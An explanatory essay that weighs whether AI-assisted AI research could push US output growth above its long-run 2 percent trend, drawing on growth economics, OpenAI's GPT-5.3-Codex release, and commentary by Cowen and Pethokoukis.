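# The "Boom Loop" Argument: Could AI That Improves AI Break the Long-Run Growth Trend?

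## The two percent growth trend and how economists explain it

The "boom loop" is a claimed cycle in which better artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up research, the research yields better AI, and the economy grows faster as a result. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, and other writers who favour faster growth made the case in February 2026, after OpenAI said that one of its models had helped to create itself. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, and these writers think AI that improves AI could push growth above that trend. How plausible this is depends a good deal on why growth has been so steady. Economists have a fairly well-developed explanation, though they dispute parts of it.

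### The record since 1870

The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, corrected for inflation. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2015) combines the official national accounts, which go back to 1929, with Angus Maddison's historical estimates for earlier years. In this series, GDP per person rises nearly seventeenfold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars). It grew by an average of 2.03 percent a year between 1870 and 2007. It fell by almost 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak.

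The steady trend is odd given how much people invented in the meantime. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, the tractor and the semiconductor each automated some part of the economy, yet none of them made growth accelerate, as Jones (2023) points out in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*. Computers are the extreme case. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop machine now holds 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. The internet had no lasting effect on the growth rate either.

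Growth has not been perfectly steady. It averaged 1.76 percent between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007. Over 78 years, that difference of about half a percentage point leaves income more than 40 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The timing roughly fits electrification. In *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts nearly a century from the discovery of the principles of electric power to its effect on productivity. Commercial lighting came in 1879, but the large gains came between 1920 and 1940, once factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their floors to suit. So one could argue that electricity raised the growth rate a little. Jones warns against reading a rising trend into the figures, because growth since 1950 has fallen and then partly recovered, averaging 2.50 percent up to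 1973, 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995, and 2.13 percent from 1995 to 2007. The safest conclusion is that no technology since 1870 has shifted the long-run rate by more than about half a percentage point.

Perhaps new technologies do not matter much to the growth rate, or perhaps growth would have slowed without them and a great invention every few decades kept it at 2 percent. Jones leans towards the second view and notes that AI might therefore be the latest such invention and only postpone a slowdown.

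Growth of about two percent a year is recent. In Western Europe and the United States, average income only doubled between the year 1 and 1820. It then grew at 1.24 percent a year to 1900 and at 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, therefore call constant exponential growth a recent anomaly and see no reason to insist that the rate cannot rise again. History does contain at least one large acceleration, but it took generations and began from a rate close to zero.

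### Growth accounting

To find out where growth comes from, economists split it up. In the simplest version output depends on labour, on capital (machines, buildings, software) and on how productively the economy combines them, which gives

growth of output = growth of TFP + α · growth of capital + (1 − α) · growth of labour

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. Statisticians can count hours worked and estimate the stock of capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) is whatever remains after they subtract the other two contributions. It is the usual measure of technical progress, but a rough one, since everything else that affects output ends up in it too, including how well the economy puts talented people into the right jobs.

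Government statisticians usually apply the method to labour productivity, meaning output per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimates that output per hour grew by about 2.1 percent in 2025, and attributes 0.8 percentage points of this to TFP, 0.9 to more capital per hour and 0.4 to a more skilled or experienced workforce. TFP accounts for a larger share of growth over longer periods. Jones finds that output per hour in private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, with TFP accounting for 2.0 points. His figure is high partly because he counts investment prompted by better technology as part of TFP's contribution. TFP grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1948 and 2018 on the Bureau's narrower definition (*MFP, output, and combined inputs*).

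Both sets of figures show the same timing for the productivity slowdown, which economists have never convincingly explained. The Bureau's figures show TFP growing at 2.0 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, not at all from 1973 to 1981, and at 0.7 percent a year from then until 1997. The slowdown was entirely in the residual, since the contributions of capital and education to growth did not fall.

Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s. The Bureau's index of output per hour, published in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), grew about 1.6 percent a year from 1987 to 1995, 3.1 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.7 percent over the next three years. Most of the improvement was again in TFP, and it coincided with the spread of computers and the internet. Daly recalls firms redesigning whole processes around software, much as factories had once done around the electric motor, though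 she also notes that deregulation, globalisation and stable energy prices helped. The episode matters for the boom loop because it is the best recent example of an information technology raising measured growth. The extra growth, about one and a half percentage points a year, lasted nine years and left output per hour some 14 percent above the earlier trend, but it stopped even though computers kept improving.

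Since then TFP growth has been modest, at 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### Why ideas matter more than machines

Growth accounting divides growth among its sources but doesn't explain what drives each one. Capital alone cannot keep income per person rising for long, because a second computer helps a worker less than the first did, and a tenth hardly helps at all. Education has a similar limit, since people can spend only so many years in school.

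Ideas are different because they are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this point in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. He reasoned that a firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same number of workers and machines, reusing the design of the first. So doubling the physical inputs doubles output, and if the design also improves, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the amount of capital per person but on the world's total stock of ideas.

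And ideas come from research. Growth economists describe the link with an "idea production function", which in its common form is

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and S is research effort, such as the number of researchers adjusted for their skill. The constant θ is the general productivity of research. If the exponent λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The important exponent is β. If it is positive, each further percentage improvement in technology takes more effort than the last. If it is zero, as in Romer's original model, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever.

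Suppose that β is positive and that technology grows at a steady rate. Then the right-hand side of the equation has to be constant. S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of A, and the two must cancel. Hence

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of S

The steady rate depends on how fast research effort *grows*, not on its size. The economy also tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster than this for a while, the A^(−β) term shrinks faster than research effort expands, and growth slows again.

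The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, r, has become important in arguments about AI. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (When λ equals 1, summing the equation over time shows that A is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, ignoring the starting stock, so doubling that effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β).) If r is one third, cumulative research effort must double three times for technology to double once.

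The same ratio determines what happens if technology does the research. If AI systems replaced human researchers and each improvement in technology made them proportionally more productive, S might rise in proportion to A. The growth rate of A would then be proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as technology advances. If r is below 1, improvements still lead to further improvements, but growth slows.

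### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that β is positive. It compares growth rates with research effort for the US economy as a whole and for a range of industries, products and firms. Almost everywhere, it finds that effort rose steeply while growth stayed flat or fell. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which amounts to growth of 35 percent a year, sustained for decades. By the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

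Research effort on chips doubled roughly every ten years, and chip density doubled five times in that period, so r is about 5. Jones states the same result as a β of 0.2, with λ set to 1. For corn and soybean yields, β is around 6 or 7. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3, which puts r near one third. These values are hard to compare because a doubling of chip density is worth far less to the economy than a doubling of TFP. With β at about 3 for the whole economy, research effort has to grow by almost 4 percent a year, doubling about every 18 years, to keep TFP growing at 1.3 percent a year.

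On this account, the 2 percent trend looks like the result of a long build-up that cannot go on indefinitely. US investment in research, software and creative works rose from about 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent in recent years. Jones attributes 1.3 points of the 2 percent growth since the 1950s to TFP, 0.5 to education and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. Of the 1.3 points, 0.7 came from a rising share of resources going into research, 0.3 from better use of talent and other resources, and only 0.3 from a growing population. Shares cannot rise for ever, and education is already levelling off. Without some new source of research effort, growth might eventually fall towards 0.3 percent, or lower still if populations shrink. AI that merely held growth at 2 percent could therefore be making a large contribution, even though the trend would look unchanged.

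Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute this premise in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026; first issued as a US Census Bureau working paper in 2025). They object that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas, but infer their number from productivity growth, assuming the two move one for one, and then adjust β until the equation fits. If something else held productivity back, such as regulation or weaker competition, Bloom and colleagues would wrongly attribute the effect to research.

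Fort and colleagues therefore measure the two steps separately. They linked patents to Census records for 1977 to 2021 on all private US firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period, although they fell among firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on. When a given firm spent 10 percent more on research, the increase went with about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. The second step did not weaken either. Firms whose patent stock grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and the association was strongest in the later years. But the growth common to all the firms, after allowing for their patents, declined from the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less readily from one firm to another.

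*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), a second Census paper, reaches a compatible result for manufacturing. Returns to research there rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but rivals made each firm's innovations obsolete sooner.

How much this weakens the case for a positive β depends on what a patent measures. If each patent raises technology by the same *percentage*, more patents per dollar is inconsistent with ideas getting harder to find. But if each adds a fixed *amount* to a growing stock, a steady number of patents per researcher still means a falling growth rate, and the finding rules out only values of β above 1. That would exclude the aggregate estimate of 3 but not a positive β of 1 or below. Fort and colleagues concede that their firm-level estimates predict the flow of patents and do not guarantee a faster growth rate, though they add that the growth rate of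 the total patent stock has risen. They also grant that patents are only some of the ideas that matter. The dispute is unresolved, and it affects where a boom loop might fail. If Bloom and colleagues are right, each advance will take AI researchers more research than the last. If Fort and colleagues are right, inventions may come easily enough but do little for output, because too few firms can use them.

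Both sides accept that the United States spends far more on research than it did fifty years ago and that its economy grows no faster.

### What "faster growth" can mean

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. A quantity growing at g percent a year doubles in roughly 70/g years, so income doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent and 23 years at 3 percent. At 30 percent, a threshold some economists use for "explosive" growth, it doubles in 2.6 years (the 70/g rule is inaccurate at rates this high). Over a 70-year life, income doubles twice at 2 percent and three times at 3 percent. At 30 percent, it would double twice in about five years.

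Talk of breaking the growth trend conflates three different outcomes. One is a rise in the *level* of output, after which growth returns to its old rate. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* imagines that AI makes all software free. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. Output would certainly rise, but the boost to growth would end once the price reached zero, because it could fall no further.

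More research can have the same kind of effect, which is less obvious. Suppose that AI doubled effective research effort overnight and that effort then went on growing at its previous pace. Take the aggregate values, λ = 1 and β = 3. TFP growth would jump at once from 1.3 to 2.6 percent a year. Technology would then be advancing faster than effort, and the growing difficulty of research would start to pull the rate back down. Jones derives the time it takes to lose half of the extra growth:

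half-life = (1/(β·g)) · ln((g₀ + g)/g₀)

where g is the steady rate and g₀ the rate just after the jump. Here it comes to about ten years. In the end technology would be 26 percent more advanced than it would have been (2 to the power of one third), and growing at 1.3 percent again.

Research effort would have to grow by nearly 8 percent a year indefinitely, instead of 4, to hold TFP growth at 2.6 percent. For TFP growth to keep rising, the growth rate of research effort must also keep rising, as it does in a closed loop with r above 1. Trammell and Korinek describe a comparable case in which robots build robots and also improve, so their numbers double in the first year and triple in the second.

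The table follows income per person along four paths, each starting from 100.

| Path | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year throughout | 122 | 181 | 269 |
| An extra 20 percent over the first decade, then 2 percent a year | 146 | 217 | 323 |
| 3 percent a year throughout | 134 | 243 | 438 |
| 2 percent a year at first, the rate doubling every decade | 122 | 390 | about 27,600 |

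These paths are easy to confuse early on, though they are clearly different after fifty years. The one-time gain of 20 percent looks like growth of almost 4 percent a year while it lasts, and people on that path stay richer than those on the steady 3 percent path until the nineteenth year. The accelerating path cannot be told apart from the ordinary trend during its first decade. A few years of strong productivity figures would therefore fit a repeat of 1995 to 2004 just as well as they would fit the boom loop.

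## The release of GPT-5.3-Codex and the argument built on it

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for Codex, its programming agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps by itself, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what fails). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Several writers took the release as a sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and some asked how this would affect the economy.

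### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's staff used early, unfinished versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help complete the model. They used them to debug the training run, manage deployment (getting the model onto servers where customers can reach it) and diagnose test results.

OpenAI gives several examples. Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, track patterns during training and propose fixes. It also built applications that let them see how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used it to improve the "harness", the software around a model that supplies it with tools and context, and to trace faults affecting users. During the launch it helped to add and remove graphics processors as traffic rose and fell. A data scientist puzzled by results from the trial period used it to build new data pipelines, and Codex then summarised thousands of data points in under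 three minutes.

One example comes closer to a measurement. A researcher wanted to know how much more work the model got done in each turn of a conversation. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users replied with pleasure or annoyance, and how far the task had progressed, then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. According to the report, the new model made more progress per turn and asked fewer questions. This result describes users' sessions and is weak evidence about the speed of AI research. It also depends on rules written by the model being assessed.

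OpenAI offers only testimony about how much its research sped up. It describes a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams, and reports that many of its researchers and engineers consider their jobs fundamentally different from two months earlier. It does not estimate how much time Codex saved. The announcement's "25% faster" figure refers to how quickly the finished model runs for users, a gain OpenAI credits to better infrastructure.

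The missing estimate matters because a team can use a tool heavily and still save only a modest amount of time. If debugging, deployment and analyzing tests took up 30 percent of the time needed to develop a model, and Codex cut that to zero, the project would take 70 percent as long as before, so development would be about 1.4 times as fast. The team could truthfully call Codex instrumental even though the speedup was far less than tenfold.

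Some headlines nevertheless announced that Codex had built itself. An Ars Technica article published on the day of the release, *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026), called this an overstatement. OpenAI had made no such claim, and the jobs it listed were similar to those some ordinary software companies already gave to AI.

Ars Technica was right about the headlines. None of OpenAI's examples shows the model inventing a new training method or deciding what its successor should be able to do. Anthropic, a rival developer, describes a similar limit in *When AI builds itself*. Its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, the company reports, but large gaps remain in their judgement about which goals to choose. Anthropic regards that judgement as what separates today's AI from a system that could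 design its own successor.

But the objection weakens the headlines more than the growth argument, because a feedback loop does not require autonomy. If ordinary engineering help lets the same staff produce better models sooner, and those models give more help, the loop operates even though people still do part of the work.

A stronger reason for doubt is that technologies have contributed to their own improvement before. For decades, engineers have used computers to design the next generation of chips. Yet Moore's law did not speed up, and keeping it going took more and more researchers. For the argument to hold, AI's help with AI research has to be large, and it has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

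### The argument in four premises

OpenAI made no claim about economic growth. Getting from a model that helps with its own training to an economy that outgrows its 2 percent trend takes at least four premises:

1. AI systems now do enough of the work of AI research to make that research substantially faster.
2. The gains feed on themselves, because each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next one by more than the next one has become harder to achieve.
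3. Better AI also speeds up invention outside AI, in fields such as medicine, energy and manufacturing.
4. These inventions raise output per person across the whole economy, by enough to show up against a 2 percent trend and for long enough to count as a change in it.

If all four hold, output per person grows faster than it has since the late nineteenth century and continues to do so.

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is relevant almost only to premise 1. It shows that AI did part of the work at one of the leading companies. The premise requires that, but it also requires a substantial speed-up, and OpenAI published no figure for one.

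A single release can't show whether the gains are self-reinforcing, because it is only one turn of the loop. Testing that would require following several generations of models. The test is whether GPT-5.3-Codex shortened the work on its successor by more than earlier models had shortened the work on GPT-5.3-Codex, after allowing for the successor being harder to make. This is equivalent to asking whether the returns to research, r, are above 1 when the technology does its own research. OpenAI's examples are compatible with either answer.

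If r is below 1, the economy might still do well for some years, as it did between 1995 and 2004. So premise 2 is necessary for predicting that growth will keep accelerating, but not for predicting a temporary boom.

AI can also raise output without inventing anything, by doing the work of bookkeepers or programmers more cheaply. This doesn't depend on premise 3. But as with free software, the boost to growth is temporary unless AI keeps taking over new kinds of work.

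OpenAI published one result on work across the wider economy, and it showed no improvement over GPT-5.2, an earlier and more general model. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 both scored 70.9 percent on OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test that gives AI models well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, such as making presentations and spreadsheets, and counts how often the result equals or beats a professional's. A test of isolated tasks is a poor guide to national output, but this result is a reminder that a model can get better at the skills its makers use without getting better at office work in general.

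A chain of premises is also less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together a chance of about 24 percent. If news from OpenAI made premise 1 certain, that figure would rise to 34 percent. These numbers are only an illustration of why even conclusive evidence that AI speeds up AI research would leave most of the argument still to be made.

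### Cowen's arithmetic on release dates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. In *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, Cowen (2026) described that day as a historic turning point because AI had done much of the programming behind both models. Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and the author of *The Great Stagnation*. He reported that people inside Anthropic were claiming Claude wrote effectively 100 percent of the code behind the company's products. He acknowledged that the extent of human guidance was debatable, and disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

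Cowen then estimated how much faster AI might improve, in passages he reprinted in *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* on the blog Marginal Revolution. "Recursive self-improvement" is the field's usual term for AI systems doing some or all of the work of producing better AI systems. OpenAI's previous Codex release had come on 18 December 2025, less than two months earlier, whereas gaps of six months or a year had been common. At the new rate, he reasoned, there could easily be four major updates in a year. But the updated models would also help make the next ones, and if the interval fell to a month by the third update, the later part of the year could bring six more updates. He wrote that the exact result depends on the numbers assumed, but that the pace of improvement might soon be five to ten times higher.

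His estimate of four updates a year is cautious, since the actual gap of 49 days would give seven. His range of five to ten follows fairly directly from the release dates, since monthly releases are six to twelve times as frequent as releases every six to twelve months. The argument is weakest where he infers the pace of improvement from the frequency of releases. A company that used to release one large update a year can release twelve small ones without making any more progress.

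OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and the model it replaced after those 49 days show how much improvement can vary within a single release.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve real software engineering problems in four programming languages | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | Complete freelance programming jobs | 76.0% | 81.4% |
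| Cybersecurity Capture the Flag | Find and exploit security flaws in practice systems | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work on a computer through typed commands | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Carry out tasks on a visual desktop | 38.2% | 64.7% |

GPT-5.3-Codex made a very large gain in using a desktop, which brought it close to the human score of about 72 percent, but it gained less than half a point on the main test of software engineering. Someone counting releases would record one major update in either case. The software engineering score is arguably more relevant than the desktop score to whether AI is getting better at the work that produces AI, though Terminal-Bench also tests skills that a coding agent needs.

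The time between two releases also differs from the time it took to make the second one. OpenAI attributes the rapid improvement of Codex to research projects that had run for months or years across the company. Such projects overlap, and two may finish within weeks of each other. A single short gap could come from faster research, more projects running in parallel, or a decision to release sooner.

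Cowen himself lists several things that would slow the pace. AI systems will need human guidance to improve themselves for the foreseeable future, which he thinks limits how fast they can improve. A legal department may have to approve each release, and someone has to write a marketing plan. Preparing data, fitting the model into products and testing its safety all add delays, and energy and computing power are getting more expensive.

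Such delays limit how much AI can speed up releases by speeding up programming. Suppose that of the 49 days between the two Codex releases, programming took 28 and everything else took 21. If AI made the programming ten times faster, the interval would fall to about 24 days, so releases would come only about twice as often. Even infinitely fast programming could not bring the interval below 21 days. Part of the GPT-5.3-Codex release was delayed in this way. Subscribers could use the model at once, but OpenAI held back access for programmers who wanted to connect their own software to it, because the company was still working out how to provide this safely. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the company had added safeguards against misuse.

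So Cowen makes a strong claim about premises 1 and 2, at least for the next few rounds of improvement, and a limited one about premise 3. He expects chip design and drone software to advance much more quickly. He also expects games companies to test new ideas sooner, small teams to do work that now takes large software firms, and films to benefit. Chip design matters most here, because better chips would help produce better AI. His other examples mostly concern software or things made with it. The passages he reprinted contain no estimate of economic growth and no policy proposal. They support the view that AI will improve faster, but they omit the steps from there to a conclusion about GDP.

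### Pethokoukis between two camps

James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, has long been interested in the case for very fast growth. Pethokoukis (2023), in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?*, reported a study that put AI-driven explosive growth this century at "about as likely as not", and added, "I'll take it!" In November 2025 he interviewed Tom Davidson, a researcher who models how quickly AI might improve itself, in *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, for Faster, Please! He introduced the subject as a "self-reinforcing loop of innovation" and explained that optimists are far more excited by AI as a research assistant that speeds up science than by the automation of customer service. The idea of AI as a research assistant amounts to premises 2 and 3 together.

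His posts of February 2026 are much more guarded, and they do not greet GPT-5.3-Codex as the start of the boom. He published *The pause before the gale* in Faster, Please! on 6 February, the day after the release, in a week when investors were selling shares in software companies for fear that AI would take their business. He thought the sell-off premature. He found it plausible that for the next five years or so AI would gradually spread into office software, logistics and medical administration, and that productivity would rise mainly in the minority of firms willing to reorganise their work.

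The gains would come afterwards. He cites a research note in which the bank Morgan Stanley expects AI investment, including its effect on productivity, to add 0.41 to 0.43 percentage points to GDP growth in 2026 and 2027. By the bank's count, only about 10 percent of firms were using AI regularly in late 2025. As he reads the note, growth may soon start to come from higher TFP and no longer just from spending on equipment. The note's main evidence is the time horizon of AI models, the length of task that they can complete, which was then doubling about every seven months according to the research organisation METR. (By November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.)

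These figures are modest by the standards of the growth argument. An extra 0.4 points is less than a third of what the 1995 to 2004 revival added to growth in output per hour. Even the better future Pethokoukis describes "on the far side" has productivity and wages growing at the rates of the 1990s "and beyond", so most of what he was hoping for in that post has happened before, although it did not last.

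His reply to Matt Shumer followed on 11 February. Shumer, the founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, had written an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which spread widely on X. As Pethokoukis summarises it in Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety*, the essay compared the moment to the early days of Covid, when a few people knew what was coming and most did not. Shumer argued that AI had gone from a useful assistant to a general substitute for mental work, that it was now helping to build better versions of itself, and that systems that rival most human expertise could arrive soon. He advised individuals to start using the best AI tools now and make them part of their daily work.

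Pethokoukis agreed with the advice but rejected the comparison with Covid. He was willing to concede a lot about the technology, though he kept in mind that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks human-level AI still needs one or two major breakthroughs. His doubts were about the economy. Firms take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, and the spending can lower measured output at first. As AI makes some services cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on things that are hard to automate, such as health care. And when many parts have to work together, the slowest one limits the whole.

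He also raised a point that writers on AI and growth often miss, which he takes from the economist Dietrich Vollrath. People tend to work less as they get richer, retiring earlier and working shorter weeks. GDP per person is output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person. If AI raised the growth of output per hour to 4 percent a year, and people responded by cutting their hours by 1 percent a year, GDP per person would grow at only about 3 percent. They would be better off than the GDP figure suggests, because they chose the free time. But the growth trend is measured in GDP per person, so shorter hours would make it harder to break.

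All of these objections concern what happens after AI has improved. They are reasons to doubt premise 4 and, to some extent, premise 3, but not premises 1 or 2. If Pethokoukis is right, AI could improve itself as quickly as Shumer expects and the growth rate might still change slowly. He already expects better models, so news of them from AI companies is little evidence against his position. Only evidence from the rest of the economy could show that he is too cautious.

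*The End of Work?*, published by Faster, Please! on 22 February 2026, argues that any forecast should start from economic history. It gives the example of a programmer, who can start using an AI tool almost at once, while a large firm first has to put it through security and legal review, find the money, change its procedures and train thousands of people. It quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on "two exponentials", one for what AI can do and a slower one for its spread through the economy. The remark is telling because Anthropic would profit if AI spread as fast as it improved.

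His main objection to explosive growth, in the same post, comes from the economist Ben Jones (not Charles Jones, whose work on ideas and growth was discussed earlier). Growth of 30 percent a year would make existing machines and skills obsolete faster than ever before. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be almost 14 times as large, compared with 1.2 times at 2 percent. Ben Jones expects the owners of those machines and the workers with those skills to try to block the change. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth.

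The strength of this objection depends on how the gains are shared. An economy growing that fast could afford to compensate the losers generously, and people might resist less if they expected to be paid. But they would have to trust the promise, and past governments have not given displaced workers much reason to trust them. The objection also applies mainly to very high growth rates. It is much weaker against a rise from 2 to 3 percent, which would be a historic break in the trend but would involve no more upheaval than many countries have lived through.

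Pethokoukis came closest to stating the loop himself on 7 May, in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (Pethokoukis, 2026). He wrote that AI systems were already highly capable assistants for programmers, and that agents able to run experiments, debug models and optimise chips with little supervision were now emerging. Next they would turn to AI research, and each generation would help to build the following one more quickly: "Better AI begets better AI." No single breakthrough would be necessary, because the acceleration would compound. This is a stronger version of the technological case than he gave in February, when he stressed the breakthroughs that Hassabis thought were still missing. In his subtitle he calls both the evidence for self-improvement and the bottlenecks real.

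He also defines the Singularity, a word that usually refers to a runaway increase in machine intelligence, as a period of economic growth so fast that standard economics stops being a useful guide. This makes the claim testable in principle, because such growth would show up in the national accounts. It also builds premises 3 and 4 into the definition, because every step in the loop he describes takes place in the development of AI rather than in the wider economy.

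Over the summer he drew comparisons with the 1990s. His Faster, Please! article *How would Alan Greenspan approach the AI boom?*, written after the former Federal Reserve chair died in June, described how productivity and share prices had risen together while commentators spoke of a "New Economy". The comparison should worry optimists as well as encourage them, because most of the commentators who announced a permanent change were wrong.

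In July, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, discussed AI 2040, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He judged that the economic argument "isn't great" even for a reader who accepts the technological one. A week later, *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (Pethokoukis, 2026) described the two sides of the debate as he sees them. The "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the express train that connects Washington, New York and Boston, is held mostly by economists at large banks, government institutions and think tanks. They regard generative AI as an important technology, the next stage of the computer revolution, but see no strong evidence that it will soon transform life as we know it. The opposing "San Francisco Consensus" is that superintelligence will arrive fairly soon, for good or ill.

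Pethokoukis places himself in the first group, "both geographically and intellectually", so he deliberately looks for evidence that that group is too cautious. By July he had found nothing he considered decisive, but he thought the evidence as a whole suggested continuous improvement with considerable upside.

The two groups disagree on fewer points than the labels suggest. An economist in Washington can accept that AI is improving AI and still forecast 2.5 percent growth, because the forecast depends mostly on how firms, regulators and consumers respond. An engineer in San Francisco can be right about next year's models without having any particular insight into how hospitals will use them. They contradict each other only when the engineer infers fast growth from fast AI progress, or the economist infers from slow growth that AI isn't improving much.

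Pethokoukis wants AI development to continue without needing Washington's approval. He argued for this on 8 May in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (Pethokoukis, 2026), after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find security flaws. He accepted that Mythos had changed the political debate but denied that it had changed "the right answer". He had long doubted that governments would do much to delay AI. His reasons, given in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026), were the history of social media regulation, the size of AI's potential benefits, political polarisation, competition with China, and his low opinion of the Trump administration's ability to manage such an effort. By the end of July he had become less sure, and wrote that fear of self-improving AI "might actually lead to a slowdown". Such a slowdown would directly affect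 premises 1 and 2, which his economic objections had left intact.

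## How much AI speeds up AI research

By November 2026, published estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research ranged from less than 1.5 times to about 12 times. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things. Some researchers report how much more they personally get done. Outside evaluators test models on set tasks and, in one case, measured how fast a company's models were improving. Premise 1 of the growth argument concerns research as a whole, which can speed up much less than many of the tasks within it.

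### Which steps AI can do

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has sorted the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The six categories are deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, applies these categories to the company's own coding agents.

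In January 2026, code made up the largest share of the agents' output. By August, their output had grown in every category, especially technical help for researchers and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

In November, OpenAI published newer success rates, which Udinmwen (2026) summarises in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. Without human help, they completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So agents can do most of the work of monitoring experiments and much of the ordinary programming,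 but difficult engineering still needs people. Researchers also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before September.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. This would make the organisation's total workforce about four times its human one if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's. OpenAI doesn't claim that it is, and warns that such activity is easy to count but hard to interpret. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had far more computing power than the year before, which would have raised the number anyway.

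It also reports that several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though nobody has published how much time researchers used to lose to it.

### From one step to the whole

Suppose that researchers spend half their time on work that AI can do ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 50 days for the other half and 5 for the accelerated half, so 55 in all, and research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster,

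speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the result for different shares.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole, if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole, if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The share of the work that AI speeds up matters more than the size of the speedup. In the 55-day project, the work that AI doesn't speed up takes 91 percent of the time, so making the coding ten times faster again would save only another four and a half days. Extending AI to more of the steps would save much more. For the same reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

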